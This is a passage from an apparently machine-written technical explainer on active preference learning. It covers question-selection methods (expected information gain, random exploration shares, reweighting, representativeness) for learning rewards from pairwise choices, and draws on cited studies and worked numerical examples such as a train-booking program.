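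Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil past a stove or coffee past a laptop, with one or two neglected features. They scored each method by the true reward of the 20 movements it ranked highest. Across 20 combinations, the new prior beat standard EIG questioning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one stove scene.

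Explanations did less well in simulation. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The robot learned quickly about the feature it had named but learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. Because the method caps the length of the weight vector, a growing weight on the named feature forced the other weights to shrink. When perfectly chosen explanations were added to the standard method, its performance leveled off at a lower level than without them.

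The benefits were larger with real people. Twelve participants answered ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks, with and without the new prior and with and without explanations. The prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). Each helped by a similar amount alone, and using both helped most. Participants found the questions easier with explanations, and their average workload score dropped from about 25 to 17 out of 100.

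The results probably differ in part because the simulated people already weighed every feature correctly, so an explanation could only take information away. Real people can't attend to everything, so a hint may make their answers more reliable. But the researchers made the test easier by telling participants what to want, including keeping the cup away from the laptop, and by giving the robot the correct list of neglected features. We don't know how well explanations work when people have their own goals and the robot may have misjudged what it is missing.

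Steering attention can also introduce a new error into the response model. Suppose the booking program asks a customer to focus on price and then leaves travel time out of its model, but the customer complies only partly. For them, the fast train's higher fare lowers utility by 1 and the time saved raises it by 3, so with β = 1 they pick the fast train 88% of the time. Because its model omits travel time, the program infers that they prefer higher fares, and further answers strengthen that inference. Some participants' comments suggest that real people might not comply fully. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help.

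### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Designers can also train people to follow a particular response model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people who had learned the scoring of a grid game to compare short paths of a vehicle in it. The *partial return* model assumes that people prefer the path that collects more points, while the *regret* model assumes that they prefer the path whose moves fall least short of the best available ones.

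With ten people in each group, training made answers fit either the partial return model or the regret model significantly better. When people trained in one game and answered questions about another, training still worked for partial return but not for regret, which is harder to calculate. The researchers suspect that the regret group was tired.

Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted answers significantly toward partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly shift them toward regret. In a version of the game that involved chance, a wording meant to promote a third model significantly shifted answers toward regret instead.

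A better fit to the model doesn't guarantee better learning, either. People trained on partial return in the same game matched that model more closely than untrained people did, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the partial-return model, because answers that follow it may not be enough to identify the reward. Since they taught everyone the game's scoring, the experiments can't show whether such training would distort how people express their own values.

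### Fine trade-offs

Suppose the program has to determine whether a customer would pay slightly more or slightly less than $30 to save an hour. The customer can easily decide whether to buy the hour at $5 or at $100, but the program can already predict those answers. Only a price near $30 is informative, and the customer will find that choice hard.

Under Boltzmann choice, the program can avoid this problem by raising the stakes. Saving ten hours for $300 multiplies the utility gap by ten, so the customer answers much more reliably. In Shubatt and Yang's account, the larger question needn't be easier, because the options also become about ten times as dissimilar. If that is right, every question about some trade-offs is hard, and the program must ask hard questions repeatedly or leave those trade-offs unresolved.

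A program that puts extra weight on easiness is more likely to leave trade-offs between features unresolved. Bıyık and colleagues, for example, suggest an optional scoring term that favours questions where one feature differs far more than any other. Such questions are simple to interpret, but they reveal little about how much of one thing a person would give up for another.

In simulations from *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a method that favored questions near the boundary between preferring one option and preferring the other needed 413 questions to reach 10% error, compared with 563 when questions were chosen by mutual information and 958 when they were chosen at random. The test included both close and lopsided comparisons, so the harder questions didn't improve accuracy on close calls at the expense of the rest. But they couldn't make up for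 a wrong form of utility. With the same method of choosing questions, a linear reward model never reached 10% error, while a more flexible one kept improving.

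## What do random questions add, and how many are enough?

A program can hedge against a wrong response model by drawing a question at random from the target distribution with probability ε, and otherwise asking the one with the highest EIG. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest this for adapting any method that would always pick the top-scoring question. They borrow the idea from reinforcement learning, where it is called ε-greedy exploration.

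Random questions have three uses. They keep the program's questions closer to the choices that matter, reach subjects the program wrongly treats as settled, and provide a fair test of its predictions. The number needed differs greatly among the three.

If the response model is right, including random questions lengthens the questionnaire only modestly. Suppose random questions provide, on average, half as much information as the best ones. If a fifth of the questions are random, the questionnaire must be about 11% longer to gather the same information. If random questions provided no information, it would have to be 25% longer.

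Random questions don't change how the program reads an answer, though, so an overstated β can still mislead it.

### The line and the parabola again

In the delay example, the true annoyance of a delay of x hours is x², but the program fits a straight line, and maximising EIG puts every question at either end of the range, 0 or 1. Suppose the program instead spreads a share ε of its questions evenly between 0 and 1 and puts half of the rest at each end.

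The average delay it asks about is 1/2, and the variance of those delays is (1 − ε)/4 + ε/12 = 1/4 − ε/6. The fitted slope is still 1, by symmetry. The intercept is the average of x² minus the average of x, which is the variance minus 1/4, or −ε/6. The program therefore settles on y = x − ε/6, while the best line is y = x − 1/6. The two lines are (1 − ε)/6 apart everywhere, so

long-run error = 1/180 + (1 − ε)²/36

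Random questions make the slope estimate noisier, with a variance of σ² / (n · (1/4 − ε/6)). The last three columns of the table give the total error, including noise, for σ = 1.

| Share of random questions, ε | Long-run error | Slope variance (ends only = 1) | Error after 10 answers | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.047 | 0.035 |
| 0.2 | 0.023 | 1.15 | 0.162 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
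| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 1.5 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 3 | 0.206 | 0.026 | 0.008 |

The first few random questions do much more good than harm. At ε = 0.2, the long-run error falls by 30%, while the error due to noise rises by 4%, because the slope contributes little to that error. This mixture becomes more accurate than the information-optimal questions after about 5 answers, whereas purely random questions need 24.

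The best share of random questions grows with the length of the questionnaire. It is zero up to 4 answers, about a third at 10, a half at 18 and four fifths at around 90. The share grows because more answers average out noise but not the error from a wrong model. The program should therefore ask more random questions the longer it goes on, whereas reinforcement learning programs usually explore less as they learn.

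If the true curve has only a tenth of the curvature, all of these counts become 100 times larger, as the earlier ones did. Random questions then don't improve accuracy until the program has 400 answers, so they wouldn't make a 20-question survey of one customer more accurate.

A designer can also start from the error they are willing to accept, for example by capping the bias. *Minimum variance designs with constrained maximum bias* (2025) shows that minimising noise under such a cap gives the same designs as minimising the worst-case total error, if the cap and the weights are matched. In the delay example, keeping the avoidable part of the long-run error below 0.01 requires a share of at least 0.4.

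The extra questions needn't cover the whole range to help here. *Jittering and Clustering* (2023) considers choosing questions at random near the optimal ones. If the program draws delays from within 0.1 hours of each end, its long-run error falls to 0.020, the same as with ε = 0.28. But it still never asks about a half-hour delay, so its data can't show how badly the line fits there.

### Reweighting the answers

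Bach showed that a program can also remove the bias by giving more weight to answers to questions it rarely asks. If a share ε of the questions is random, no weight can exceed 1/ε, but the noise added by the weighting can still outweigh the benefit.

Suppose the delays that matter are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, all equally likely, and ε is 0.2. The program asks about 0 and 1 42% of the time each, and about each of the nine delays in between 1.8% of the time. Answers about the delays in between get a weight of 5, and answers about 0 or 1 get a weight of 0.22. The program now converges to the best line, but the error due to noise is about 7σ²/n. Asking only random questions converges to the same line with an error of 2σ²/n, so it would work better in this example.

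Reweighting works better when the informative questions are less concentrated. *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (Azriel, 2021) derives the best distribution of questions for a program that reweights. For fitting a straight line, this distribution covers the whole range and is two to four times as dense at the ends as in the middle, depending on the noise. The formula implies that no distribution can reduce the error due to noise by more than about 5% compared with uniform questions, but a good one halves the worst-case error that comes from which questions the program happens to draw. Preference questions probably vary more in how informative they are, so selecting them carefully might gain more.

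Bach's algorithm limits the damage in two ways. It caps the variance of the weights when it chooses the sampling distribution. It then uses whichever compromise between the full correction and the existing weights has the lowest estimated prediction error.

Farquhar and colleagues worked out the correct weights for a program that draws from a fixed pool and never repeats a question. In linear regression, these weights improved predictions. In neural networks that classified images, the weights removed the bias from the estimated loss, but the trained networks were no better and often slightly worse. The researchers explain that a flexible model fits its training data too well, which makes its training loss look too low, while hard, actively chosen examples make the loss look too high. The two errors partly cancel, and reweighting removes only the second. A designer training a large neural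 reward model can't assume that reweighting will help.

Farquhar and colleagues show that if the program had no chance of asking some questions, the weighted estimate leaves out exactly those questions' share of the average loss. For example, if a booking program never asks about night trains, its estimated loss is the same as if it predicted every choice about them perfectly.

### Choosing representative questions on purpose

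Random draws are a crude way to get representative questions, because ten of them may bunch together by chance. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, build representativeness into the score instead. They first split the squared prediction error over the target distribution into three parts:

error = misspecification bias + estimation bias + 2 · (de-)amplification

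Misspecification bias is the error of the best-fitting model, which no choice of questions can reduce. Estimation bias is the average squared gap between the trained model and the best-fitting one. The last part is the average product of the gap from the truth to the best-fitting model and the gap from that model to the trained one. It is positive if the two gaps tend to go in the same direction and negative if they tend to offset each other.

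In the delay example, the three parts are 1/180, (1 − ε)²/36 and 0. The third part is zero for any straight line the program could fit, because the best line's errors average to zero when multiplied by any other line. It matters only for nonlinear models.

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. The limit is proportional to the largest ratio between a question's probability in the target distribution and its probability in training. Including a share ε of random questions keeps that ratio at or below 1/ε. The limit can be very loose. For the delay example with ε = 0.2 and unlimited answers, it is 0.32, while the actual error is 0.023.

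They conclude from this analysis that good training questions should be informative, representative and *de-amplifying*. A question is de-amplifying if the program's current prediction is wrong in the same direction as the best-fitting model's prediction, but by more, so that the answer pulls the program's prediction back towards the truth.

Their simpler rule, R-I, covers the first two properties:

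score(x) = EIG(x) · (1 − λ · M(past questions and x) / M(past questions))

M is the maximum mean discrepancy between a set of questions and the target distribution, and λ sets how much representativeness counts. Suppose one question would reduce M by 20% and another would leave it unchanged. With λ = 1, their EIGs are multiplied by 0.2 and 0, so the second can't be chosen. With λ = 0.25, the factors are 0.80 and 0.75, so the choice depends almost entirely on EIG.

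The full rule, R-IDeA, multiplies this score by a factor that favours de-amplifying questions. The best-fitting model is unknown, so the program trains a stand-in that fits the answers so far but makes different predictions from the current model. The factor increases with the gap between the two models' predictions.

This gap between the current model's prediction and the best-fitting model's doesn't show the direction of the error. Tang and colleagues present a theorem that a large enough gap guarantees a de-amplifying question, but the theorem fails in simple cases. For example, if the truth is 0, the best-fitting prediction is 1 and the current prediction is −10, the gap is 11, but the two predictions are wrong in opposite directions. The rule may still work because it selects questions where the current model is far off.

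They tested the rules in three simulations with a misspecified model.

| Problem | What was wrong with the model | Questions | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a parabola | It was a straight line | 10 | R-IDeA lowest, then R-I, random, EIG |
| Locating two signal sources | Source strength 2.5 times too high, background 4 times too low | 30 | R-IDeA lowest; R-I lower than EIG |
| Drug concentration over 24 hours | Two absorption routes instead of one | 10 | R-IDeA lowest |

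These rankings depend on the settings. When Tang and colleagues added a cubic term to the parabola and set λ to 0.25, both rules did worse than random questions. In the drug problem, R-IDeA did worse than random questions with λ = 0.25 but better with λ = 1. The reverse was true in the search for signal sources. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of settings to future work.

Representativeness can't fully explain the good results, either. In the drug and signal problems, R-IDeA asked the least representative questions of the four methods and still had the lowest error. The researchers attribute this to de-amplification, but that can't explain R-IDeA's lead in the parabola problem, where the (de-)amplification part of the error is zero for every line.

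The parabola problem also had very little noise. The true curve differed from the best line by 2.4 (root mean square), while the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.3. Azriel's formula suggests that with ten questions, choosing them at random adds about 1.5 to an unavoidable squared error of 5.7, while noise adds only 0.02. A rule that spaces its questions evenly can avoid most of the error added by random choice, which is probably how R-I beat random questions. People's choices between two options are much noisier, so a designer shouldn't expect the same gain from ten such choices.

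The method also needs a sample from the target distribution to measure the mismatch. Tang and colleagues used 200 draws in two of the problems. A booking company could use its customers' past journeys, but a new service would have to guess the distribution.

### Randomising against the worst case

Another argument for randomness comes from game theory. If a program's questions are fixed in advance, the model could be badly wrong at exactly those questions. Waite and Woods (2020), in *Minimax efficient random experimental design strategies*, study experiments where the designer assumes only a limit on the model's average squared error over a continuous range. Any fixed, finite set of questions then has an infinite worst-case error, because a tall, narrow spike in the model's error at one of the questions adds almost nothing to the average.

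Their solution is to shift every question in a good set by the same small random amount. The questions are then unlikely to hit a spike in any one place, and the worst case becomes finite. In an example with three adjustable settings and 12 runs, the upper limit on the typical prediction error was only 34% higher than for the best fixed design with a perfect model. When the model was right, the random design was about 70% as efficient as the best one.

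Randomising can help even when the model is correct. Suppose a program has three questions to fit a straight line between −1 and 1. Asking at −1, 0 and 1 gives a worst-case prediction variance of 0.83σ². Asking twice at one end and once at the other gives a variance of 0.5σ² at the first end and σ² at the second. If a coin toss decides which end gets two questions, the expected variance is 0.75σ² at each end.

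The argument requires that nature's choice not depend on which question is drawn. Abdulsamad and colleagues make the same assumption in their game, where nature's choice can depend on the probabilities of the questions but not on the draw. This seems reasonable for a customer's taste in trains, but it might fail if the wording or order of the questions changes what people want.

The infinite worst case rarely matters in practice for preference questions, because a program usually picks from a finite list. With 100 equally important questions, the error on any one of them can be at most ten times the root-mean-square error over the list. A gap that large is still a good reason not to ask everybody the same few questions.

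### Subjects the program thinks it has settled

Langford's lecture slides, *Active Learning*, give an example of a program that stops choosing cases at random too early. The data fall into four groups containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the cases. The program learns the labels of a few random cases, mostly from the large groups, and then keeps asking about the case closest to its current boundary. Even with unlimited labels, it ends up with an error rate of 5% when 2.5% was possible, because it never goes back to a small group it has misjudged. Langford suggests giving every case some chance of being asked about and weighting the answers accordingly.

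Random questions take a long time to cover a rare subject. Suppose 5% of the choices in the target distribution are between a day train and a night train, and a fifth of the program's questions are random. Then only one question in a hundred will be about night trains, and a 20-question survey has an 18% chance of including one. Surveying 500 customers would produce about 100 such answers, which is plenty for someone checking the program's predictions to notice that people avoid night trains.

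### Testing the model on random questions

A program can test its model by predicting each answer to the random questions before seeing it, and then comparing its predicted accuracy with how often it was right. Random questions make this a fair test for the choices that matter, whereas information-optimal questions can miss the model's error entirely, as they do in the delay example.

The random answers needn't go to waste. As long as the program records each prediction first, it can learn from the answer afterwards.

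Suppose the program expects to be right a share p of the time and is actually right a share q of the time. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, it needs about

n = [1.96 · √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

random answers. This uses the normal approximation for a two-sided test and assumes that the answers are independent. For a gap of ten percentage points, the numbers are:

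| Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Random answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 53 |
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 60% | 50% | 191 |

The number grows quickly as the gap shrinks. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes 316 answers.

A single customer can't provide that many answers. With 20 questions and ε = 0.2, each customer answers about four random ones, so 86 answers would take 22 customers. Answers from the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the test would need about 112 answers from 28 customers. Pooling answers across customers can also hide errors, because a program that is overconfident about some customers and underconfident about others may look well calibrated on average.

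The test can also detect an error too late to protect the estimates. In the delay example with σ = 1, the test needs about 280 random ratings to detect that the line y = x is too high on average, but purely random questioning is already more accurate after 24 answers. A designer who suspects a particular error can test for it with fewer questions, for instance by choosing them by expected discriminatory information. About 125 ratings of a half-hour delay would be enough here.

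Farquhar and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the number of answers needed. The test questions can also be chosen adaptively, with the results reweighted to correct the bias this introduces. During training, that bias can offset overfitting, but a test involves no training, so they see little downside to correcting it. The program must still give every question in the pool some chance of being chosen.

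### Asking the same question twice

Repeated questions can test the assumed noise without anyone knowing what the customer wants, and they need far fewer answers. A customer's two answers to question N, the near-tie, differ about 1.3% of the time if β is 10 and 47% of the time if it is 1. Suppose the program asks three customers question N twice each and rejects β = 10 if any of them changes their answer. It will reject β = 10 about 4% of the time when β really is 10, and about 85% of the time when β is 1.

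Real people may be harder to tell apart from the model. In the kidney study, participants gave their usual answer to some controversial pairs about 86% of the time, so the same person's answers to the same pair would differ about 24% of the time. A program that assumed β = 10 and a gap like N's could ask 12 people the same question twice and reject its model if at least two of them changed their answer. This test would detect that level of inconsistency about 82% of the time, with a 1% risk of rejecting a correct model.

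A better test for lapses is a question with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a fast, cheap train and a slow, expensive one. If customers tap at random on one question in ten, they will choose the slow, expensive train 5% of the time. About 60 such questions, spread over many customers, give a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these mistakes. The questions have an EIG of zero, so the designer has to add them by hand.

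Repeating a question shows only whether a person answers it consistently. Someone who always avoids night trains will give the same answer both times, however wrong the model is about why. People may also remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If weeks pass between the two questions, a different answer may mean the customer's preferences have changed.

### How large should the share be?

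There is no general rule for choosing ε, the share of random questions, in preference learning. The best share for accuracy depends on how wrong the model is, and a designer who knew the size of the error would probably have fixed the model. The evidence also comes from other kinds of problems. Farquhar and colleagues used regression and images, Waite and Woods used regression, and Tang and colleagues simulated physical measurements. None of them tested different shares of random questions with people choosing between two options.

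The number of random questions needed for testing is easier to determine, and testing doesn't have to take much of anyone's time. A service with many customers could include one random question in each customer's 20-question survey, a share of 5%. After 86 customers, it would have a reasonable test for a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Each answer would come from a different person, so correlation within a person wouldn't matter. If the model fails the test, the designer can raise the share of random questions while looking for the cause, but nobody has worked out how far to raise it.
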